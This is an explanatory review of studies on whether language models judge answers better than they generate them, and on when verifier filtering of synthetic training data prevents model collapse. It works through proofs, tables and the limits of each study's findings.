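Stricter selection helps only up to a point in some methods. In the tournaments, each round generally added less accuracy than the one before. Song and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers that the verifier mistakenly favors, which make up a larger share of the remaining candidates as the weaker ones drop out.

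Song and colleagues also paired different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew when a more capable verifier checked the same generator, and shrank when the same verifier checked a more capable generator. Having a small model check a larger one did not always help. They attribute the smaller gaps to stronger generators making errors that are harder to detect. That may be true, but a more accurate generator also has less room to improve, so a smaller gap doesn't prove it.

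### Trivia and Sudoku

The trivia questions came from Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with short answers. Song and colleagues expected little benefit from judging here, because a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor recognise it. As expected, no filter raised accuracy by as much as one point in any model family, and one lowered it by 2.3 points. However, they used only multiple-choice judging for this task, which was the less reliable method in mathematics.

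Sudoku is the standard example of a problem that is easy to check, so it should have been the opposite case. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4 by 4 grid, each with one solution, and let the models reason in writing when solving and when checking.

Among the Qwen-2 base models, filtering raised the accuracy of only the one with 72 billion parameters, from 8.8% to 25.8%. Size alone was not enough, since among the Llama models with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 gained 5.5 points but Llama-2 and Llama-3 became slightly less accurate.

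Low accuracy doesn't explain why filtering failed to improve the smaller models. If the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had accepted correct grids three times as readily as incorrect ones, filtering would have raised its accuracy from 2.1% to about 6%. But its accuracy barely changed, so it could hardly tell correct grids from incorrect ones. Song and colleagues suggest that during pre-training, models had seen many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

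Even for the largest Qwen-2 model, about three quarters of the accepted grids were wrong, although a short program that applies the rules would have rejected them all.

### How models learn to recognise facts

In 2026, Davidson and colleagues reached a different conclusion about facts by controlling what the models had seen. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They trained eight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences and tested the models during training.

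They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by proposing either the right cure or a wrong one and asking whether it was correct. They averaged the scores on right and wrong proposals, so a model that always answered yes would get 50%.

In all four model families, verification improved before generation. For a while, models could judge a fact well above chance but almost never produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never fully closed in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. The training loss, the error that developers normally monitor, fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

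Verification also outlasted generation. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in the larger models.

Updating a fact caused a different problem. After training on sentences with a new answer, the models stated only the new one, but they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The new sentences contained no information that the old answer was wrong. A developer who used such a model as a verifier could let outdated statements into the training data even though the model no longer produced them.

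Davidson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4, released in 2026, and Google's Gemini 3. The researchers couldn't control these models' training data, so they compared facts that people write about more or less often: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024.

The models could neither state nor verify facts that had little coverage. They could verify but not reliably state facts with somewhat more coverage, and they could do both for facts with a great deal of it. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

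The models were worse at rejecting plausible mistakes. In a test on the American singles chart, they rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later. Using a second model as the judge would not remove all the shared errors. On the share index, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each more than 90% accurate, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

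### Why the two studies of facts disagree

Davidson and colleagues think Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen the Natural Questions facts often enough to generate answers as well as they could verify them. That is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy, which ranged from 6% to 46%. A mixture of well-known and unknown facts could also produce a small average gap, because neither kind contributes to it. But a large benchmark probably contains some half-learned facts too, so exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

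The studies also measured different things. Davidson and colleagues compared accuracy on generation and verification questions, while Song and colleagues measured how much a model's judgements improved a set of its own answers. Suppose a model always answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and gives each of the other 60 the same wrong answer every time. Even if it judged every answer perfectly, keeping the best fifth of its answers to each question would leave accuracy at 40%, because filtering can raise accuracy only on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Davidson and colleagues would record 100% for verification and 40% for generation, whereas Song and colleagues would record a gap of zero.

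Another difference is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers to be judged, whereas a model that filters its own output has to reject mistakes it has just made. If GPT 5.4 judged its own basketball scores as well as it judged the ones they supplied, about 87% of the accepted scores would be correct, up from 50%. The figure would be lower if the model accepted its own mistakes more readily, but Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering over several samples, so their experiments don't show how much lower.

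One measure for models that judge their own answers is the share of answers the model judges correctly minus the share it gets right. A verifier that accepts everything scores zero. But a verifier can score high without being useful for filtering. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects everything judges 90% of the answers correctly and scores +80 points, but leaves no data to train on.

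### Checking difficult proofs

Comparing the accuracy of verdicts and answers causes a similar problem in research on difficult mathematics. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could check proofs step by step. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

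Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, had too little support or relied on an earlier error. The researchers then asked 29 models to grade the same steps.

Pandit and colleagues compared two rates on each problem for the three models that wrote the solutions. The solve rate is the share of steps the model got right when writing its solution. The verification rate is the share of those steps on which its verdict agreed with the human experts. The verification rate was usually higher, and they concluded that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it.

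The comparison sets a very low bar. A verifier that marks every step correct without checking any has a verification rate equal to the solve rate. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, for example, it agrees with the experts on those six. To do better, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

Llama-3.3-70B, one of the weakest verifiers in the study, accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts still agreed with the experts on about 61% of steps across all the solutions, more than the 58% that were correct. Comparing those two percentages would make verification look easier than generation, even though the model missed most of the errors.

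The grading rule also helps the verifier. One mistake early in a proof can make many later steps wrong, and each wrong step lowers the solve rate. A verifier that finds the mistake can get credit for rejecting every step that depends on it.

Filtering whole solutions is a better test of whether a verifier could select good training data. Pandit and colleagues count a solution as correct only if every step is correct. Their published rates correspond to 42 correct solutions and 158 flawed ones, so 21% were correct before filtering. The table shows what would remain if a developer kept only solutions in which the verifier accepted every step.

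| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions accepted (of 158) | Share of accepted solutions that are correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 78% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 69% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 39% | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 132 | 24% | 3 |

The best verifiers would have improved the data a great deal. They accepted slightly fewer correct solutions than the weaker verifiers did, but rejected far more flawed ones. These figures pool solutions from three generators, so they don't measure how well each model filters its own solutions.

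Pandit and colleagues hope that verifiers can be less powerful than the best generators. Their results give some reason for doubt, because the models that ranked higher as verifiers tended to be better at solving difficult problems. They suggest that a model may need some ability to solve such problems in order to check them.

The study also supports the claim that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. The three models that wrote solutions all caught a larger share of Claude Sonnet 4's errors than of the other two models' errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. Unlike the gap, the share of errors caught doesn't fall simply because a generator makes fewer errors.

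Easier tests can make a verifier look more accurate than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps in mathematical reasoning, scored 78.3 out of 100 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. All the verifiers in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

Giving a verifier more time to reason helped it check proofs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 to 74.6 on a score that balances accepting right steps against rejecting wrong ones. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over several quick judgements made almost no difference. In Davidson and colleagues' tests of facts, more reasoning did not meaningfully improve overall verification. Extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score.

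## How filtering rescues a single round of training

A developer can't tell from a positive generation-verification gap whether a model trained on the filtered data will be any good. Feng and colleagues worked out when it will be for a simple case in which every example belongs to one of two classes, then tested the idea on a matrix problem and on news summaries. They studied a single round of training, not the repeated loop that Yi and colleagues analyse.

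### The two-class theorem

In the simple case, each example is a list of measurements with a true class. The measurements of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, and the two clouds are equally large and overlap. The measurements come from the real distribution, and only the labels are synthetic. Three numbers describe the round:

- p, the share of examples that the generator mislabels
- φ (phi), the probability that the verifier keeps a correctly labelled example
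- ψ (psi), the probability that the verifier keeps a wrongly labelled example

The verifier can work without the true labels. It can be another trained classifier that keeps an example whenever its prediction matches the generator's label.

The new model is a logistic regression, which separates the classes with a flat boundary and gives each class a probability. Feng and colleagues define its accuracy as how often its predictions match those of the best possible classifier. Even that classifier makes mistakes because the clouds overlap, and in their simulations it was right about 94% of the time.

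They prove that as the amount of data grows without limit, the new model's accuracy goes to 100% if p is below a certain value and to 0% if p is above it. This value is the breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The formula follows from asking when most of the surviving labels are correct. Out of all the examples, a share (1 − p)φ survive with a correct label and a share pψ survive with a wrong one. Correct labels are in the majority when:

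pψ < (1 − p)φ

Adding pφ to both sides gives p(φ + ψ) < φ. Dividing by φ + ψ gives p < φ/(φ + ψ), which is the same as p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

A bare majority of correct labels is enough because the model picks whichever class it gives the higher probability. For the two clouds, the equations in Feng and colleagues' proof put the model's probability for the true class between 50% and the share of surviving labels that are correct. If 67% of the survivors are correct, that probability is between 50% and 67%, so the model picks the right class every time despite its uncertainty. If only 43% are correct, the probability is between 43% and 50%, and the model picks the wrong class every time.

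Without a verifier, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 0.5. An oracle, a verifier that never makes a mistake, has φ = 1 and ψ = 0. Its breakdown point is therefore 1, so any generator that is sometimes right is good enough.

A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones has a breakdown point of 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9), or 0.75. If the generator mislabels 60 of 100 examples, the verifier keeps 36 of the 40 correct labels and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 67% of the labels it keeps are correct and training succeeds. If the generator mislabels 80, the verifier keeps 18 of the 20 correct labels and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 20% to 43%, but training still fails. The table gives the results for this verifier at five error rates, with unlimited data.

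| Generator's error rate | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Gap in points | Model trained on unfiltered data | Model trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 92% | 12 | perfect | perfect |
| 40% | 60% | 82% | 22 | perfect | perfect |
| 60% | 40% | 67% | 27 | exactly wrong | perfect |
| 80% | 20% | 43% | 23 | exactly wrong | exactly wrong |
| 90% | 10% | 25% | 15 | exactly wrong | exactly wrong |

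### Why a positive gap is not enough

The gap is almost the same at error rates of 40% and 80%, and filtering doesn't change the outcome in either case. This follows from the odds that a label is correct, which are (1 − p):p before filtering, where p is the error rate. Filtering multiplies these odds by φ/ψ, which is 3 for this verifier. At an error rate of 80%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is still less than even.

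The gap is positive whenever φ exceeds ψ, meaning the multiplier is greater than 1. For filtering to rescue training, the multiplier must exceed p/(1 − p), which depends on how often the generator is wrong. If the generator is wrong 99% of the time, the multiplier must exceed 99, so a verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels must let through fewer than about 0.9% of the wrong ones.

The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of φ to ψ. A much stricter verifier that keeps 9% of the correct labels and 3% of the wrong ones has the same breakdown point of 0.75. The developer must generate ten times as many candidates to get the same amount of data, but with unlimited data this doesn't reduce accuracy.

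The table also shows that, oddly, filtering changes the outcome only for error rates between 50% and 75%. Guessing at random between two equally common classes gives an error rate of 50%, so this verifier rescues only generators that are worse than guessing. A developer who knew that a generator was this bad could reverse its labels instead. The theorem implies that, for any generator better than guessing, unlimited unfiltered data would be enough.

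This happens because each example in a two-class problem has only one possible wrong label. Suppose instead there are ten classes and the generator's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. At an error rate of 80%, the same verifier still keeps 18 correct labels and 24 wrong ones, but each wrong class gets fewer than three of the 24. A model that learns the most common label would choose the correct class even though most of its training labels are wrong. By this reasoning, the breakdown point would be about 96%. If the errors all fell on one wrong class, it would be 75% again.

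The result also depends on the model always giving its most probable answer, but chatbots often sample their answers. If a sampling model copied the proportions of its training data perfectly, training on data that are 43% correct would make it right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for the generator. For such a model, any positive gap brings some improvement, and there is no breakdown point.

### When errors cluster

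The theorem assumes that any two examples of the same class are about equally similar, so there is no difficult region where wrong labels could collect. In practice, wrong labels often collect among hard examples. Suppose 100 examples pass the filter, of which 90 are easy and correctly labelled and 10 are hard and all wrong. The dataset is 90% correct, but a flexible model trained on it would learn the wrong answer to every hard example.

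A verifier that is itself a classifier can cause this problem. It keeps the labels that match its own predictions, so with two classes, every label it keeps is wrong wherever its prediction is wrong, regardless of the share of correct labels in the dataset as a whole.

Feng and colleagues also simulated the two-class problem with limited data, training generators on 100, 300 or 900 real examples. They filtered the output with an oracle or with verifiers whose boundaries were tilted 7.5 or 15 degrees from the true one. Models trained on the oracle's selection did as well as models trained on correctly labelled data.

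When the verifier was tilted by 15 degrees, models performed best after training on about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. In an earlier version of the paper, Feng and colleagues attribute this decline to wrong labels that the verifier let through. They add that a weak verifier may do harm when the generator is already fairly accurate.

The theorem doesn't predict this decline because it describes only the limit of infinite data. Clustered errors are a plausible cause. A new model can learn only roughly where the verifier's boundary lies from a small sample, but it can learn the verifier's mistakes in detail from a large one. A developer with a weak verifier can't assume that more accepted data is better, and would need a test set of real examples to find the right amount.

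### Predicting eigenvalues

In a harder test from linear algebra, Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to compute the five eigenvalues of a symmetric 5 by 5 matrix. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and its eigenvalues describe how it stretches space in different directions. The generator learned from 200,000 real examples.

An answer counted as correct if its five errors added up to less than 1% of the sum of the true eigenvalues, ignoring minus signs in both sums.

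The generator was right 20.2% of the time with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next symbol. Feng and colleagues then used beam search to collect several of its most probable answers for each matrix. They counted how often at least one of these answers was correct, and how often the most probable one was.

| Candidates per matrix | At least one is correct | The generator's favourite is correct |
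|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

The generator's 50 candidates included a correct answer three times as often as its single answer was correct. Choosing among them by the generator's own probabilities did not improve accuracy and, if anything, lowered it slightly, so those probabilities did not separate good answers from bad ones.

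Feng and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on the generator's output. The earlier version of their paper has the most detailed results and gives the best of five training runs for each dataset. The table shows the share of answers within 2%, 1% and 0.5% of the truth.

| Training data for the new model | Examples | Within 2% | Within 1% | Within 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the generator itself, for comparison) | – | 66.9% | 20.2% | 2.4% |
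| Greedy answers, unfiltered | 1 million | 60.5% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Greedy answers within 2% of the truth | 1 million | 72.1% | 20.2% | 2.3% |
| Best of 10 candidates | 1 million | 73.9% | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Best of 50 candidates | 1 million | 84.0% | 33.4% | 4.9% |
| Greedy answers within 2% of the truth | 12 million | 80.1% | 26.3% | 3.4% |
| Greedy answers within 1% of the truth | 12 million | 95.1% | 50.1% | 8.6% |

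Training on unfiltered output produced a model less accurate than its generator (60.5% against 66.9%), which is what Feng and colleagues mean by collapse. The two-class theorem would suggest a different result, because about two thirds of the unfiltered answers were correct by the 2% standard, well over half. But with greedy decoding the generator always makes the same error on the same matrix, so its errors don't average out as random noise would, and a new model can learn to imitate them as well as the correct answers.

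The filter's strictness mattered a lot. With a million examples, filtering at 2% improved accuracy when measured by the 2% standard, but not by the two stricter standards. With 12 million examples, tightening the filter from 2% to 1% almost doubled the share of answers within 1% of the truth.

In the published version, Feng and colleagues tested filters that kept every answer within 1% of the truth and a fixed fraction of the rest. When the filter let everything through, a model trained on ten million examples was still worse than the generator, which had been trained on one-fiftieth as many. Accuracy rose steadily as the filters let through fewer wrong answers, and it nearly doubled with the oracle.

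With ten million examples, the new model outperformed its generator once the filter's breakdown point, p*, reached about 0.65. Such a filter lets through about 54% of the wrong answers, so quite a poor filter was enough to avoid collapse.

Feng and colleagues write that 0.65 is close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem would predict, but their other figures don't support this. A greedy accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of 79.8%, and they also report on their conference poster that about 80% of the outputs failed the 1% test. At that error rate, only about 32% of the answers that passed the leaky filter would have been correct, so the new model would have beaten its generator without a majority of correct labels. That is possible because there are many ways to get five eigenvalues wrong, and because beating a generator that is right a fifth of the time is much easier than being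 perfect.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that less leaky filters produce better models, but it does not confirm the breakdown point. It is also a controlled test rather than a practical method, because the oracle had to know the true eigenvalues, and a developer who knows them can train on them directly.

### Starting from scratch or from the generator

The gains in the table came from new models trained from scratch. Developers often continue training an existing model instead. When Feng and colleagues did this, even a filter that made no mistakes did not prevent collapse. They fine-tuned the generator on a million of its own greedy answers, all within 2% of the truth, and its accuracy by that standard fell from 66% to 61.8%. Unfiltered answers gave almost the same result, 61.6%.

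The greedy answers that pass a filter are ones the generator already gets right, so it learns little from them. This doesn't explain why the generator got worse, but it fits the finding that choosing the best of 50 candidates raised its accuracy to 74.1%, because the best candidate is often an answer the generator would not have given by itself.

The effect of the same data on other models depended on their initial accuracy. Fine-tuning on the filtered greedy answers raised one model's accuracy from 62% to 72.9% but lowered another's from 93% to 82.1%. Even fine-tuning on the best of 50 candidates lowered the stronger model's accuracy to 87.3%. Filtered output from a weak generator can therefore damage a strong model, even if most of the answers that pass the filter are right.

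### Summarising the news

News articles have no single correct summary, so summarising them is closer to ordinary text generation. Feng and colleagues used the English part of XLSUM, a dataset of news articles with professionally written summaries. It has 307,000 training examples and 11,500 test examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, on an eighth of the training set, then had it summarise all the training articles.

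They measured quality by Rouge-1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the words of a summary and those of the professional one. They compared four ways of selecting summaries for training:

- at random
- by the Rouge-1 score itself, which acted as the oracle
- by how probable each summary was according to the generator
- by how probable it was according to Llama-3, a newer Meta model that they had fine-tuned on the full set of professional summaries

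Researchers kept an eighth, a quarter or a half of the model-generated summaries and fine-tuned Llama-2 on each selection. Training on randomly selected summaries gave worse results than training on the same number of professional summaries. With more randomly selected data, the fine-tuned model nearly matched the model that generated the summaries.

The oracle did best, and a model trained on the highest-scoring eighth of the generated summaries even outperformed one trained on all the professional summaries. Feng and colleagues used the same score to select the data and to test the model, which makes this result less remarkable. A summary may also score higher on word overlap because it uses predictable words, and the score doesn't measure whether the facts are right.

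Llama-3 was a better summariser than the generator, with a Rouge-1 score of 0.345, and its training on the professional summaries of all these articles gave it information that the generator lacked. But it was not a useful verifier, because its selections were about as good as random ones. The generator's own selections were better, and training on them produced a model that outperformed the generator.

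Feng and colleagues explain this with the theory. φ and ψ depend on both the verifier's accuracy and how its judgements relate to the generator's, and Llama-3's judgements were less closely related to Llama-2's output. In the earlier version, they advise developers to try the best available model first, then a strong model whose judgements correlate with the generator's.

However, a verifier's correlation with the generator can't be helpful in itself. In the two-class problem, a verifier identical to the generator would agree with every label, so φ and ψ would both be 1 and the filter would remove nothing. The method of judging might also explain the result. The probability Llama-3 assigns to a particular wording may be a poor measure of whether the summary covers the right points. Llama-3 might have done better if the researchers had asked it for a verdict on each summary.

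To compare these verifiers, Feng and colleagues extended p* from right-or-wrong answers to scored ones. A summary that scores 0.4 counts as 40% correct and 60% wrong. Suppose the generator writes two summaries that score 0.4 and 0.2, and the verifier keeps only the better one. It keeps 0.4 of the 0.6 points of correctness, so φ is 0.67, and 0.6 of the 1.4 points of wrongness, so ψ is 0.43. This gives a p* of about 0.61.

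Verifiers with a higher p* produced better models, and Feng and colleagues recommend using p* to choose a verifier before training. But under this definition, p* is above 0.5 exactly when selection raises the average score, so it is the generation-verification gap in another form and no longer marks the point at which filtering rescues training. Even Llama-3 averaged only 0.345, so the generator's "error rate" was above 0.65, and the theorem would require the selected summaries to average more than 0.5. There is no obvious reason why a word overlap of one half should be the threshold. Calculating p* also requires professional summaries of at least a sample of the articles.

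### Why the generator's own selections helped

The generator's probabilities helped it choose between summaries but not between eigenvalues. Feng and colleagues point out that the generator was doing a different job in each case. In the matrix problem, it had to pick the best of several answers to the same question. In the news task, it wrote one summary per article and then picked which articles and summaries to keep. Seven eighths of those articles were not in its training data, so they added new information.

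The choice of articles must have mattered, as well as the fact that they were new, because the random selection drew on the same articles and did not beat the generator. Millions of new matrices did not prevent collapse in the eigenvalue experiment either. Feng and colleagues suggest that the generator favoured examples that are easy to learn, which would let a new model perform well with less data. The generator may also have been more confident about the articles it summarised well, which is consistent with its selections having a higher p* than Llama-3's.

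This kind of self-selection lets developers choose which questions to train on, provided they have a supply of new ones, but it does not correct the answers. If the generator is confident about a type of article that it always summarises badly, those summaries will pass the filter.

### Real questions and synthetic answers

The largest gains in Feng and colleagues' experiments came from oracles that had the true answers, although they conclude in an early draft that "verification is all you need" to keep improving models with synthetic data. The inputs were also real or easy to produce correctly: measurements from the true distribution, random matrices and published articles. The generators supplied only the labels, eigenvalues and summaries.

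This leaves out part of the original problem, which is that a model stops producing rare cases. A generator that only answers questions can't lose rare questions this way, although a filter can still remove them.

Suppose 10% of the questions are of a rare type, and the generator answers 90% of the common questions correctly but only 10% of the rare ones. Out of every 100 questions, an oracle would keep 81 common ones and one rare one. Every remaining answer would be correct, but the share of rare questions would have fallen from 10% to about 1%. Keeping the best candidate for every question would preserve the proportions but let in some wrong answers. Developers could also give the remaining rare questions more weight, but Feng and colleagues tested only selection and left weighting, rewriting and other ways of improving the data to later work.

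## What happens when judging and retraining are repeated

Feng and colleagues did one round of filtering and training. If the retrained model becomes the next generator and the same verifier judges its output, any systematic error in the verifier affects the model again in every round. Yi and colleagues worked out the end point of such a loop for linear regression, then ran the loop on images of handwritten digits and on news summaries.

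### A verifier with a centre and a tolerance

Training a linear regression model means estimating how much weight to give each input. If the model predicts the price of a house from its floor area, for example, the weight is the price per square metre.

In this theory, the verifier has its own weights, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts a synthetic example if the answer is close enough to the value these weights predict. It outputs only yes or no, so the developer never sees the weights. The verifier's bias is the distance between its weights and the true ones, and its selectivity is how close an answer must be to the predicted value to be accepted. If houses really sell for $3,000 per square metre and a surveyor judges prices by a figure of $3,300, his bias is $300. It stays $300 no matter how far a price can be from his valuation before he rejects it.

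The developer first estimates the weights from real data. In each round, the developer adds random noise to the model's answers and re-estimates the weights using only the answers the verifier accepts. The real data are not used again, so the verifier is the only source of outside information after the start.

### The error after one round

Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts. Synthetic variance is the random error from having a limited number of accepted examples. Verification variance is the random error from the first model that remains after filtering. Verification bias is the systematic shift when the verifier's centre differs from the truth. Filtering improves on the original estimate when it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

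Their formula for estimating a single average shows the trade-off. Suppose the real values have a standard deviation of 1, and the first estimate is the average of 100 of them, so its expected squared error is 1/100, or 0.01. The verifier accepts any synthetic value within 1 of its centre. Cutting off a normal distribution one standard deviation either side of its mean reduces the variance from 1 to 0.29. If the centre is exactly right and 1,000 synthetic values pass, the expected squared error is about:

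0.29/1,000 + 0.29²/100 ≈ 0.0011

This is about a ninth of the original error. Most of it is verification variance (0.29²/100), which more synthetic data would not reduce.

If the centre is wrong, the verification bias adds to this. One round moves the estimate about 71% of the way to the centre, so a centre that is off by 0.1 adds about 0.07², or 0.005. Filtering stops helping once the centre is off by more than about 0.13. The first estimate is typically off by 0.1, so a verifier can improve a model even if its centre is slightly less accurate than that estimate.

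A verifier that improves a weak model can make a strong one worse, because the tolerable bias shrinks as the model improves. With 10,000 real values and 100,000 accepted synthetic ones, filtering helps only if the verifier's centre is within about 0.013 of the truth.

Yi and colleagues also simulated one round with eight weights, 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones, and the results closely matched their formula. The error changed smoothly with the verifier's bias, whereas Feng and colleagues found a sudden switch from success to failure at the breakdown point.

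### Where the loop ends

In the long run, Yi and colleagues prove, the model moves to the verifier's centre. Apart from sampling noise, each round multiplies the distance between the two by a factor of at most ρ (rho), a constant below 1:

expected squared distance after k rounds ≤ ρ²ᵏ × starting squared distance + sampling noise

If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the noise vanishes and the model ends up exactly at the centre. With a fixed number, the model keeps fluctuating around the centre, but the fluctuations don't build up. For a single average estimated with ρ = 0.8, a standard deviation of 1 and n accepted values per round, the noise term never exceeds about 2.2/n. Without a verifier, the expected squared error would grow by 1/n every round.

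The verifier therefore keeps the error from growing without limit, but the formula doesn't include the true weights, so the loop ends at the verifier's centre even if that centre is wrong.

The verifier's selectivity affects only how quickly the model reaches the verifier's centre. For a single average, ρ is 0.29 if the verifier accepts values within one standard deviation of its centre and 0.77 if it accepts values within two. The more tolerant verifier still brings the model all the way to the centre, even though it rejects fewer than 5% of the outputs of a model already there. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited data needs several rounds, because each round removes only part of the initial error.

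Suppose there is no noise, the true value is 1.0, the verifier's centre is 1.2, and a developer's model starts at 0.6. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the verifier's centre by 0.8.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from verifier's centre | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.480 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.384 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.893 | 0.307 | 0.107 |
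| 4 | 0.954 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 1.003 | 0.197 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 1.043 | 0.157 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 1.136 | 0.064 | 0.136 |
| 20 | 1.193 | 0.007 | 0.193 |
| Long run | 1.200 | 0 | 0.200 |

The model passes the true value around round five, then drifts away from it until the error settles at 0.2. A stricter verifier that halves the model's distance from this final position each round would take it past the true value by round two, but the final error would be the same.

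Yi and colleagues call the outcome collapse if the long-run error is larger than the first model's error, and improvement if it is smaller. The loop in the table counts as improvement because the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although stopping at round five would have left almost no error. If the model had started at 0.9, the same verifier would have doubled its error from 0.1 to 0.2, which counts as collapse. If the model had started at 1.6, its error would have fallen steadily from 0.6 to 0.2, and the model would never have passed the true value.

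A developer needs real test data, or a second judge with different biases, to tell when to stop retraining. The verifier's acceptance rate can't be used for this, because it keeps rising as the model approaches the verifier's centre, including after round five.

### Keeping or adding real data

The loop in the table discards old data after every round. Suppose the developer instead keeps the original real data and adds an equally large batch of accepted examples each round. If filtering still moves the average of each new batch a fifth of the way from the current model to the centre, the model takes about 345 rounds to pass the truth, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the last. It still ends up at 1.2. Keeping the old data delays the harm from a biased verifier so long that the harm may not matter in practice, but it also delays the gains.

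Adding fresh real data changes where the model settles. If real data made up a fifth of each round's training set, the model in the table would settle at about 1.09, which would cut the lasting error by more than half.

### What the theorem assumes

The verifier must reject errors in both directions. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects only values above some limit, the estimate never settles and keeps reaching new lows. Removing only high values keeps pulling the average down. A judge that rejects long answers but never short ones could similarly make a chatbot's replies shorter and shorter.

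The theory also leaves out the loss of rare cases. The developer knows the true amount of noise and adds it back in every round, so the model can't lose its spread. If the developer had to re-estimate the spread too, even a verifier centred exactly on the true average would shrink it. Suppose the verifier accepts everything within two original standard deviations of the true average, and the developer fits a normal distribution to the accepted samples. With unlimited samples, the fitted variance falls to 77% of the original after one round and to 60% after three.

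Yi and colleagues also choose the inputs so that the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems, each with the same number of accepted examples. They compare this to collecting data on distinct topics such as politics, sports and mathematics. Because these numbers are equal, the filter can't remove more of a difficult topic than of an easy one. In further simulations with random inputs, the model still moved towards the verifier's centre.

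### Handwritten digits

In their main experiment, Yi and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on 500 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The verifier was a classifier that estimated how likely an image was to be real. In each round, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of generated images for each digit and retrained the generator on them. They selected within each digit because easy digits would otherwise have crowded out hard ones.

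Image quality was measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of images, where lower is better. The best filtered loop reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images degraded severely.

The verifier supplied much of the information behind this result. The strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 real images, so the loop passed some of that information to a generator trained on only 500 real ones. Such a loop is most useful when a good verifier is available but its training data are not.

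Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the weak ones led to an early plateau or to decline. When the generator had already learned from all 60,000 images, the verifier had no real images that the generator lacked. Filtering then did not improve the generator's FID, although it still prevented the severe decline of the unfiltered loop.

The clearest sign of a late reversal came from another measure, the negative evidence lower bound, which is high when the model gives real test images low probability. It fell for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then rose to about 111 by round 50, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images each round changed how fast it fell at first, but it ended at a similar value in all three cases.

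FID kept improving while this measure got worse. The digits looked sharper and cleaner, but the model became worse at accounting for real handwriting. A developer who tracked only FID would have missed the decline.

Yi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the verifier's biased centre. They also say that the verifier rejected a disproportionate share of the kinds of images that are harder to generate. The experiment kept the top 10% of images rather than everything within a fixed tolerance, which may have narrowed the range of handwriting in each round. The results support the prediction of early gains and later losses, but they can't separate the effect of a biased centre from that of a loss of variety.

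### News summaries

Yi and colleagues also extended Feng and colleagues' news experiment to 15 rounds. They used SmolLM2-135M, a smaller language model with 135 million parameters, and XSUM, a dataset of news articles with very short summaries. In each round, they retrained the model on the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professionally written ones.

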